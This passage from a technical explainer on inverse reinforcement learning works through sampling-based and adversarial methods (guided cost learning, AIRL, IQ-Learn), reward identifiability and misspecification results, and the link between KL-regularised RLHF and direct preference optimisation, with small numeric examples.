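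That is far fewer samples than the KL rule implies for trajectories of 100 steps. It was probably enough because the test didn't require an accurate Z. Boularias and colleagues judged each reward by its best policy, which they computed with the true transition probabilities, and a rough gradient can be good enough to find a reward that does well on that test.

Path-integral IRL places its samples closer to good behaviour. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013) samples trajectories near the demonstrations, which need only be locally optimal, and fits a convex objective with a penalty that removes unhelpful features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) repeatedly fit the cost on the current set of samples, find the best trajectory for that cost, and add it to the set, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm adds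 policies to its list.

According to Finn and colleagues, both methods drop the division by m(τ) and weight each sample by exp(R(τ)) alone. This changes the model by making the sampler, in effect, the reference distribution. For the coin-tossing driver, the three routes get probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as in the LMDP, instead of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. That may be desirable for a coin-tosser, but a sampler that stays near the demonstrations already accounts for much of the demonstrated behaviour, which leaves less for the reward to explain.

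### The partition function as the value of a control problem

The samplers so far don't improve much as the reward changes. The variational bound behind the causal-entropy model shows how to improve them. A policy's expected return plus its entropy falls short of log Z by the KL divergence of its trajectories from p. In a deterministic environment some policy matches p exactly, so the divergence can reach zero and

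log Z = max over π of { E_π[R(τ)] + H(π) },

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's trajectories.

The coin-tossing driver has an expected return of −0.87 and an entropy of 1.04, which sum to a lower bound of 0.17 on log Z, whose true value is 0.56. This bound is also the average of log Ẑ when Ẑ comes from a single trajectory, since log Ẑ is then R(τ) − log π(τ). The average rises to 0.35 with two trajectories and to 0.52 with ten. Drawing more samples or improving the policy that produces them can close the gap.

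Putting the identity into the log-likelihood turns fitting into a game:

max over θ, min over π of { E_demo[R(τ)] − E_π[R(τ)] − H(π) }.

The reward player adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score higher than the policy's trajectories. The policy player adjusts the policy to maximize expected reward plus entropy. With a linear reward, the reward player can't improve further once the policy's expected features match those of the demonstrations. Computing Z exactly amounts to fully optimizing the policy before each reward update. The methods below improve the reward and the policy together.

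### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues' algorithm, guided cost learning, repeatedly runs the current policy on the robot, updates the reward by importance sampling with all the trajectories collected so far, and slightly improves the policy for the new reward plus entropy. Because the trajectories come from successive policies, m(τ) is the average of those policies' densities. To improve the policy, the algorithm fits simple linear models to the robot's recent movements. It limits how much each update can change the policy because the models are accurate only near those movements.

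The policy step reduces KL(π ‖ p), but the number of samples needed to estimate Z depends on KL(p ‖ π). Suppose people pass an obstacle on the left or the right equally often, and the policy has learned only the left. Then KL(π ‖ p) is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but KL(p ‖ π) is infinite, and Ẑ will be about half of Z however many trajectories the policy draws. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* gives this coverage problem as a reason for mixing demonstrations into the samples. The mixture requires an estimate of the demonstrations' density. Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian, which would poorly describe demonstrations that split between left and right.

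They tested the algorithm on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using a neural network as the reward and 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot placed a plate in a dish rack. With a hand-written reward, it had moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, it poured almonds from one cup into a second cup, which it had to locate by camera. The figures are success rates, which for pouring means the share of almonds that landed in the second cup.

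| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Each method used between 90 and 300 sampled trajectories. In simulation, more samples generally didn't help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

The last column matters most for inferring what a demonstrator wants. In the second column, the robot keeps the policy it learned alongside the reward. In the third, it starts again with only the reward and loses most of its skill at pouring. Finn and colleagues conclude that rewards learned for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. Doing so is a sensible way to get a robot to pour almonds, but it means abandoning inverse reinforcement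 learning as a way to learn preferences.

In a smaller test that supports the use of importance weights, Finn and colleagues generated demonstrations of a moving point from a known distribution. Without the weights, the algorithm recovered roughly the right average path but too much variation around it. When they removed the entropy term from the policy step, the algorithm produced no variation.

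### Learning Z by classification

Guided cost learning is a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces samples, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample τ is real. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible discriminator outputs p(τ) / (p(τ) + π(τ)), where p is the distribution of real samples and π is the generator's distribution.

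*A Connection* builds the reward into the discriminator:

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + π(τ)).

The discriminator knows π(τ), and learns both R and the number Z. Here is the best discriminator for the seven recorded commutes and the coin-tossing policy:

| Route | Share of demonstrations | Share of policy's trips | Probability of being a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4/7 | 1/4 | 70% |
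| Mixed | 2/7 | 1/4 | 53% |
| Local | 1/7 | 1/2 | 22% |

The log odds of these probabilities are R(τ) − log Z − log π(τ). Since π(τ) is known, adding log π(τ) to the log odds gives the reward up to the constant log Z.

The paper proves that the match with guided cost learning is exact. For a given reward, the Z that minimises the discriminator's classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. At that Z, the gradient of this loss with respect to the reward is the MaxEnt IRL gradient. The generator's loss is log Z minus the sum of the policy's expected return and entropy, so the generator plays the policy's role in the game above.

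An ordinary discriminator would not reveal the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses a discriminator that is not given π(τ). Once the policy matches the demonstrations, this discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so its output contains no information about the demonstrator's reward.

### Adversarial IRL

The equivalence was a theoretical result, and the first people to implement it were disappointed. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the discriminator of whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy little guidance. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), classifies single steps:

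D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The policy earns log D − log(1 − D) at each step, which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Summing this over a trajectory again gives return plus entropy, with f as the reward. If training succeeds, f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of choosing a in s. These probabilities add to 1 in every state, so no global constant Z remains.

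The table shows average scores on two simulated walking tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", with 50 demonstrations each:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | 461 | −671 |
| GAIL | 1,359 | 1,643 |
| AIRL | 1,239 | 1,840 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on state | 1,089 | 892 |
| Expert | 1,538 | 1,811 |

AIRL and GAIL were about equally good at imitation. But the logarithm of a choice probability is Q(s, a) − V(s), the soft advantage, which depends on everything that the environment allows afterwards. It can mislead when the environment changes. In the last version of AIRL, Fu and colleagues therefore write

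f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs the values of states. To test it, they disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs, and trained a new policy on the learned g. The ant learned to crawl forwards on its hind legs and scored 130. GAIL's old policy scored −59, and the whole-trajectory method's reward led to about −45. Training on the true reward gave 315, so the learned reward was useful but a long way from perfect. The half-cheetah's score also shows that ignoring actions has a price when the reward depends on them.

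The theory behind AIRL is weaker than these results might suggest. Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's gradient matches the MaxEnt IRL gradient if f is already the soft advantage for some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward. Nothing guarantees either condition during training, so the result doesn't prove convergence. The result also assumes no discounting, although people routinely use AIRL with discounting.

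Gleave and Toyer also describe a bug that can make any of these methods look better or worse than it is. Many simulated episodes end early, for example when a robot falls over, and most implementations treat the reward after that point as zero. If the network can output only positive rewards, the robot will try to stay upright regardless of the demonstrations. In one standard test, a constant positive reward alone produces seemingly competent hopping. With only negative rewards, the robot will try to fall as soon as possible. One solution is to learn a separate reward for the time after the episode ends, but Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length tasks for comparing algorithms.

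### Avoiding the inner loop

Guided cost learning and AIRL save time by improving the policy only partly before changing the reward again. Single-loop methods go further and make only one policy improvement per reward update. The commute example shows why this can be enough. The first improvement consists of computing Q for the coin-tossing driver's policy (entropy included) and then choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). This raises the probability of staying on the highway at the exit from 1/2 to the correct 2/3. It also raises the probability of entering the highway at home from 0.5 to 0.850, close to the optimum of 0.857, which a second improvement reaches exactly.

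If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the optimum for the current reward, and the gradient is nearly right. Zeng and colleagues proved in 2022 that an algorithm of this kind converges to a point where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. For linear rewards, the likelihood is concave, so this point is the MaxEnt IRL solution. For neural network rewards, it might not maximize the likelihood.

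Another approach removes the second player. Instead of a reward, the program learns Q(s, a) directly. Q determines the soft value V and the policy, as in soft value iteration, and also the reward that would make this policy optimal:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[V(s′)].

The program doesn't have to solve a control problem, because it starts from the solution and derives the problem from it, as OptV did for LMDPs. It also uses an ordinary average over next states, which makes it the causal-entropy model, so it doesn't need deterministic transitions.

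If Q can be any function, the method only copies how often the demonstrator chose each action in each state. This is easiest to see without discounting or randomness, when the log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of the log probabilities of its actions, as shown earlier. For the seven commutes, the method learns that Q differs by log 2 between the options at the exit and by log 6 between those at home. It learns nothing about states the driver never visited. Adding 1 to both values of Q at the exit doesn't change the policy, but it adds 1 to the reward for each road out of the exit and subtracts 1 from the reward for the road into it.

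Such a method needs some restriction on the implied reward to be more than copying. The reward might have to be linear in a few features, or the program might penalise large rewards, as in IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021. Penalties need care when the environment is random. Suppose the earlier gamble between 2 and −4 now leads to states with those values instead of giving them as immediate rewards. With Q = −1, its implied reward is zero. But a program that uses one next state at a time will compute a reward of −3 or 3, and a squared penalty will be 9 in either case, even though the result is only luck. With continuous actions, the sum in V(s) also becomes an integral that the program has to estimate, though this is still much easier than a sum over whole trajectories.

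In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust see promise in combining this kind of learning from recorded transitions with economists' two-step methods, which estimate choice probabilities first and rewards afterwards. They also describe a problem with the Bellman error, the usual measure of how accurate estimated values are, which is how far those values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that are 100 too high everywhere produce an error of only 1. This mistake doesn't affect the policy, but a program that mainly adjusts the overall level of the values may get the differences between them wrong. Nguyen (2025), cited in the survey, subtracts the error at one fixed state from the errors at all other states and gets more accurate policies.

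All of these methods are subject to a worst-case limit. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for some problems with d continuous state variables and k continuous action variables, any algorithm's work grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2d + k), where ε is the permitted error in the values. For the seven-jointed arm mentioned earlier, with a motor at each joint, the exponent is 35, so halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by about 34 billion. Methods that succeed on real robots must exploit some structure that the worst case lacks, such as smooth movements or demonstrations that start the search in the right place.

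## Which reward the method recovers

MCE IRL does not determine the reward, even with unlimited computation and a record long enough to show exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state. This is true even if the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ.

### What a policy determines

In the causal-entropy model, λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V, this rearranges to

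r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that V can be any function. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward behaves as observed. They also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state add to 1. This leaves n unknowns, which are the values of the states.

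We can set V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). Looking ahead then doesn't change what the agent does, so a completely short-sighted agent could have produced any record of behavior.

Now take two rewards, r and r̃, that lead to the same policy, and let h be the difference V − Ṽ between their soft values. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

r̃(s, a) − r(s, a) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

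Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves optimal policies unchanged, and the same holds for soft policies. Shaping lowers the value of every state s by h(s), so the h(s′) terms cancel when Q is recalculated. The Q-value of every action in s therefore falls by h(s), and the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between Q-values.

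For example, someone lives in town A or town B, and decides each day whether to stay or move. The towns are equally pleasant and a move costs 1. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this person stays 73% of the time. Let h be 0 in A and 10 in B:

| Action | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Q, true | Q, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Move from A to B | −1 | 9 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
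| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2.8 | −7.2 |
| Move from B to A | −1 | −10 | −11 | 1.8 | −8.2 |

Under the shaped reward, a person earns 8 by moving to B, loses 1 for each day they stay there and loses 11 on leaving. But when later rewards are counted, staying put is worth 1 more than moving in both towns, so the predicted behaviour is the same.

### What a second record adds

We can tell the two rewards apart by observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor, say γ = 0.5. The towns are equally good, so this agent also stays 73% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the only shaping that cancels is 0.5h(s′) − h(s), so the shaped reward has 0.4h(s′) left over, a bonus of 4 for every day that ends in B. If the shaped reward were the true one, the second agent would therefore leave A 97% of the time, but it leaves only 27% of the time.

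Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Let the two agents have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities p and p̃. A change to the reward escapes notice in both records only if it is a shaping term for both agents, which means that

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action. If this equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the two policies determine the shared reward up to an added constant. In the example, the two "stay" equations give 0.1w = 0.5w̃ in each town, and the "move" equations then force w to be the same in both. New transition probabilities can do the same job as a new discount factor. A new starting state can't, because the observer already knows the policy everywhere.

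In practice, the two agents' discount factors have to differ enough for the effect to show up in the data. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the shaped reward would predict that the second agent leaves A 30% of the time instead of 27%, and detecting that difference would take several hundred choices. The agents must also have identical rewards, which is a strong assumption to make about two people.

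With a deadline, observing one agent can be enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. On the last day in the towns example, the future no longer matters, so the agent's choices show that moving earns 1 less than staying. The day before, its choices also depend on the value of one more day in each town, which shows that the towns are equally good. Together, the two days' choices determine all four rewards up to a constant.

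This works only if the agent's possible trajectories are varied enough. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the agent can get from any situation to any other, a long enough deadline identifies the reward if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A courier who always alternates between a depot and a customer violates this condition because every loop has an even number of steps. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward for every action at the depot and subtracting 1 from the reward for every action at a customer changes the return of all trips from the depot by the same amount. Letting the courier stay put in even one place removes the problem, so a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences from its behavior in a maze should let the mouse stand still.

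Random transitions can make the reward impossible to recover from any amount of data. Kim and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a uniformly random state, an agent whose reward depends only on the state will choose actions at random, whatever that reward is.

### Why linearly solvable MDPs give one answer

Dvijotham and Todorov's claim that an LMDP has a unique cost function depends on costs belonging to states, not to actions or moves, and on the observer already knowing the passive dynamics and the control cost. That leaves n unknown costs instead of nk rewards. Shaping generally makes the cost of a move depend on where it leads, which the model doesn't allow.

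The restriction may be false. Suppose that the passive dynamics in the two towns are a coin toss, and that a person who dislikes moving stays in either town e ≈ 2.72 times as often as they move. Their behavior in A requires v(B) to be 1 higher than v(A), but their behavior in B requires v(A) to be 1 higher than v(B). Both can't hold, so no assignment of costs to towns explains this behavior.

Cao and colleagues give a similar test for rewards that depend only on the state in ordinary MDPs. The test is a set of linear equations with more equations than unknowns, so most policies fail it. Adversarial IRL is similarly guaranteed to recover the reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust comment that economic applications rarely satisfy these assumptions, since people usually care about what they do as well as where they end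 up.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of MCE IRL, goes back to 1987, when Rust extended McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. In this model, each action a has a random appeal ε(a) that only the agent sees. For the model to match MCE IRL, each ε(a) must be a new independent draw from an extreme value distribution and must affect the next state only through the action chosen. The scale σ of that distribution then acts as the temperature.

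The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average ε of the chosen action. When the agent chooses a, ε(a) averages −σ log π(a | s), and averaging this over the agent's choices gives σ times their entropy. In the example, ε averages 1.31 on the 27% of days when the person moves, which more than offsets the penalty for moving. On the other days it averages 0.31. The overall average is 0.58, the entropy of a 73/27 choice.

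The two fields interpret nearly the same model differently, because in MCE IRL the policy itself is random. Rawat and Rust don't see why people would care about entropy for its own sake. However, economists have derived the same formula for one-off choices from the cost of gathering information.

Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, but they differ on whether making the person stay put every day would help. If the economist is right, it would leave the person worse off by 0.31 a day, because they would lose the moves that were worth making. If the moves are mistakes, it would leave them better off by 0.27 a day.

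Economists usually assume people's beliefs about the transitions are correct, and often fix the discount factor in advance. To determine V, they may assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, which supplies the n missing numbers. Assuming that staying is worth 0 in both towns gives the true rewards in the table. But if the person's real rewards were the shaped ones, the same assumption would still give the unshaped ones and fit just as well. The data therefore can't show whether the anchor is right, and it has to be justified on other grounds. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that quitting a series is worth zero and ends the problem, which is more plausible than most anchors. They used the fitted model to simulate prices and found that charging for the most engaging episodes while leaving weaker ones free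 raised revenue.

IRL researchers more often restrict the reward to a few features or accept any reward that trains a good policy. Rawat and Rust observe that most of these researchers want to train agents from demonstrations, which partly explains these choices.

### When the dynamics change

Suppose the road from A to B closes. Anyone who sets out has to turn back and still gets a reward of −1 for the attempt. Both actions now end in A, so only the immediate rewards matter. The person sets out 27% of the time, as before. The shaped reward is still 8 for setting out and 0 for staying, although most of that 8 was for arriving in B, which no longer happens. Using it would therefore lead us to predict that the person sets out 99.97% of the time.

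One remedy is to make the reward depend on the next state as well, so that the agent receives the shaping term only on arrival. Potential shaping is then harmless under any transition probabilities, as long as γ stays the same. Adversarial IRL has a separate function h for this reason. However, the old record contains no journey from A back to A, so it can't determine the reward for one. Where an action has several possible outcomes, the record determines only their average reward, as in the gamble at even odds.

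The commute has the same problem. The different pairs of weights that fitted the seven trips equally well differ by a potential that changes steadily from home to office. Suppose the city builds a direct highway of 5 miles beside the old one of 6:

| Reward per highway mile | Reward per local mile | Use of new highway relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | 1.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.69 | 1.26 |
| 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.85 |

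The last row, the result of gradient ascent from zero, predicts that drivers will avoid the shorter road.

Some predictions don't depend on which reward the observer picks. If the transitions stay the same and someone adds a known amount to the reward, the shaping terms cancel as before. For example, a subsidy of 1 for moving makes the person move half the time under both rewards in the first table. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies important classes of such predictions.

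### Errors in the model of the agent

So far the agent's behavior has matched the model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which departures from the model still allow an observer to infer a good enough reward. Their stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A shaped version of the true reward passes this test as long as the environment stays the same.

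By this test, MCE IRL is robust only to a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the temperature may depend in any way on the agent's reward function, but it must be the same in every state. The result therefore doesn't cover a driver who is more careful on highways than on side streets.

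An easier test requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The action model, which exponentiates ordinary optimal values, passes this test for any agent that takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. MCE IRL has no such simple guarantee, because its agents can prefer a worse action that leaves more options open. In the earlier example with three routes, if the separate route were better by 0.1, an MCE driver would still take the road shared by the other two 64% of the time. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

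None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, although they had presumed in 2022 that the effects would be small. However small the error in γ, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that their rankings are opposite.

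Suppose the observer in the two-town example believes that γ is 0.89 when it is 0.9. A shaped reward with a potential of 1,000 in B fits the record perfectly under the observer's assumption. But under the true discount factor, the shaping leaves a residual of −0.01h(s′), which is a penalty of 10 for every day that ends in B. A potential of −1,000 fits equally well and leaves a bonus of 10. The observer could therefore conclude that the person hates B or loves it, when the person is indifferent. Errors in the transition probabilities can have the same effect, because large payoffs can cancel under the assumed probabilities but not under the true ones.

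Small errors in the observed policy, such as sampling errors, can also reverse the inferred preference, because someone who slightly prefers A behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers B. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this problem.

These are worst cases. To explain a person who dislikes moving, the observer above had to choose rewards in the hundreds. An observer who penalises large rewards, or ties rewards to a few features, would not choose these. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may remove the bad cases, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Their distance also ignores how strong a preference is. Mistaking a tiny preference for its opposite does the person little harm, unless a machine then pursues the wrong preference and neglects everything else.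 The theorems show that a good fit does not rule out large errors, but they do not establish how large the errors usually are.

### How people differ from the model

The experiment by Bobu and colleagues with near-identical paths showed that people depart from the exponential rule. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021) as evidence of detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. That comparison doesn't show how much the differences distort an inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely. This is more troubling for IRL, because the discount factor is one of the inputs that has to be right.

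Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to infer both what people want and how they make decisions. The moves between towns are a small example of the difficulty, because they can be read as good choices with hidden reasons or as mistakes.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An alternative is to assume less about the demonstrators and accept a set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of demonstrators with different weaknesses. Let d_k(s, a) be the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

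max_d r · d − r · d_k ≤ ε_k,

where the maximum is over all policies and ε_k is a declared limit on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, which gives ε_k a fixed scale. Each demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set.

Suppose one demonstrator chooses the correct action out of two 95% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.05. Two others always choose the wrong action, with a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The feasible set allows the wrong action to be better by at most 0.05. MaxEnt IRL with a temperature of 1 for everyone pools the choices and estimates that the wrong action is better by 0.77. Kim and colleagues prove that for any fixed temperatures, even ones based on the declared limits, enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. Fitting the temperatures wouldn't help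 in this example, because the likelihood is highest when the two consistent demonstrators are treated as experts and the good one as random.

The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each knew a single different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

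| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 | Feasible set, 20 | MaxEnt, 1 | MaxEnt, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second row, no demonstrator was close to optimal, but together they had shown every portal. MaxEnt IRL gained almost nothing from the extra demonstrators, because each portal was ignored by 19 out of 20 of them.

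The comparison puts MaxEnt IRL at an unnecessary disadvantage, though. The baseline had a fixed temperature of 1, and its rewards had to sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs. The rewards therefore couldn't grow to compensate for a wrong temperature, and the baseline had trouble representing demonstrators who behaved consistently. Letting the rewards scale freely would make the test fairer, although the baseline would still pool the demonstrators.

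Feasible sets also require someone to supply the limits ε_k, and a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The set also always contains the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so they pick the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. This is much like the heuristics that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000.

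### When matching behaviour is enough

Defenders of IRL can reply that many users don't need the true reward because they only want to imitate a demonstrator. Skalse and Abate also distinguish imitation from learning what the demonstrator wants, and they mainly criticize using IRL for the latter.

Imitation in an unchanged environment doesn't require recovering the true reward. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, MCE IRL can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, however the demonstrator makes decisions. Even a wrong discount factor does no harm if the imitator uses it too. If the true reward is linear in the features, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also achieves the same expected reward. But with enough data, an observer who only wants to imitate could estimate the action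 probabilities directly, without inferring a reward.

The reward becomes useful when someone wants to improve on the demonstrator. If the model is correct, all the rewards that fit rank the policies in that environment identically, so it doesn't matter which one a robot maximises. In the two towns, they all imply that staying put is best. Unlike imitation, improving on the demonstrator requires the model of the agent to be correct. If the person had good reasons for each move, a robot that maximised the inferred reward would eliminate the moves and leave the person worse off, even though the model fitted the record perfectly.

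Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires knowing still more about the reward. A program that recommends routes on existing roads can use any of the three pairs of weights for the commute, but a city deciding whether to build the 5-mile highway needs to know which pair is right, and must learn this from other trips, other drivers or a survey.

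## Language models and the reference policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A special token ends the response, which then receives a reward.

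Text generation fits the reward-weighted distribution better than most earlier examples. Its transitions are deterministic, so MaxEnt IRL and MCE IRL agree. Each token also leads to a different next state, so a model that sets token probabilities also sets next-state probabilities. LMDPs assume that an agent can set next-state probabilities, although most agents cannot.

Exact computation is harder for language models, though. Dynamic programming saves work when different trajectories reach the same state, but two different texts are always different states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and there is no shortcut for summing over them.

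### The reference model as passive dynamics

Developers first train a model to imitate existing text, then fine-tune it to write responses with a high reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit this reward to people's comparisons of responses. Maximising the reward alone would make the model write only its highest-scoring responses. Developers therefore penalise departures from the model they started with, the reference model π_ref, and maximise

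E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

This is an LMDP's control problem with the whole response as a single step, so the best policy has the same form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The reference model plays the part of the passive dynamics, since it determines what the model would write without any reward, and β is the price of control.

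Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, Z = 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 1.64, so the fine-tuned model gives A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. A is still more likely, even though its reward is lower. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model, and assumed the reference model gave both answers equal probability, would conclude that A had the higher reward.

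| β | Z | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 6.36 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 2,204 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Korbak et al. (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and fine-tuning approximates the posterior. This is control as inference with the reference model as the action prior. The prior matters a great deal here because it contains everything the model learned about grammar and facts. Its probabilities also sum to 1, which keeps Z finite for responses of any length as long as rewards are bounded above.

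There are too many possible responses to compute Z(x) by listing them all, so developers use reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for this objective.

### Cancelling the partition function

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid Z(x). RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This is the exponential choice rule with two options. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the difference:

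r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model being trained in place of π*, and maximises the likelihood of people's choices. It needs no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. In the example, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer B 73% of the time. DPO therefore fits a policy with 0.5 × [log(π(B)/0.1) − log(π(A)/0.9)] = 1, which again gives π(B) = 0.45 and π(A) = 0.55. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO-based methods at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

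Like the methods that learn Q directly, DPO starts from a policy and works out the reward that would make that policy optimal. But DPO learns from comparisons between answers, so the people who supply the data only have to judge answers, not write good ones.

Comparisons between answers don't fully determine the reward, because adding any amount f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x changes neither people's choices nor the best policy. The data can show that B is better than A, but not whether either is good. This matters to a developer who wants to know which prompts the model handles badly, though not for choosing between answers. If people score single answers instead, Z(x) no longer cancels, and *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that the program must then learn Z(x) as a value for each prompt.

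The rewards of individual tokens are more ambiguous still. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that in the token-level MDP

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

In the sum over a whole response, every soft value cancels except the prompt's, which is β log Z(x). So the score that DPO implies for a token is its reward plus potential shaping. A high score may come from the token's own reward or from the soft value of the state it leads to. The same paper concludes that every language model is optimal for some reward. As the previous section showed, this is true of any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, so the result is not evidence that a model has a goal.

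### When direct preference optimisation fails

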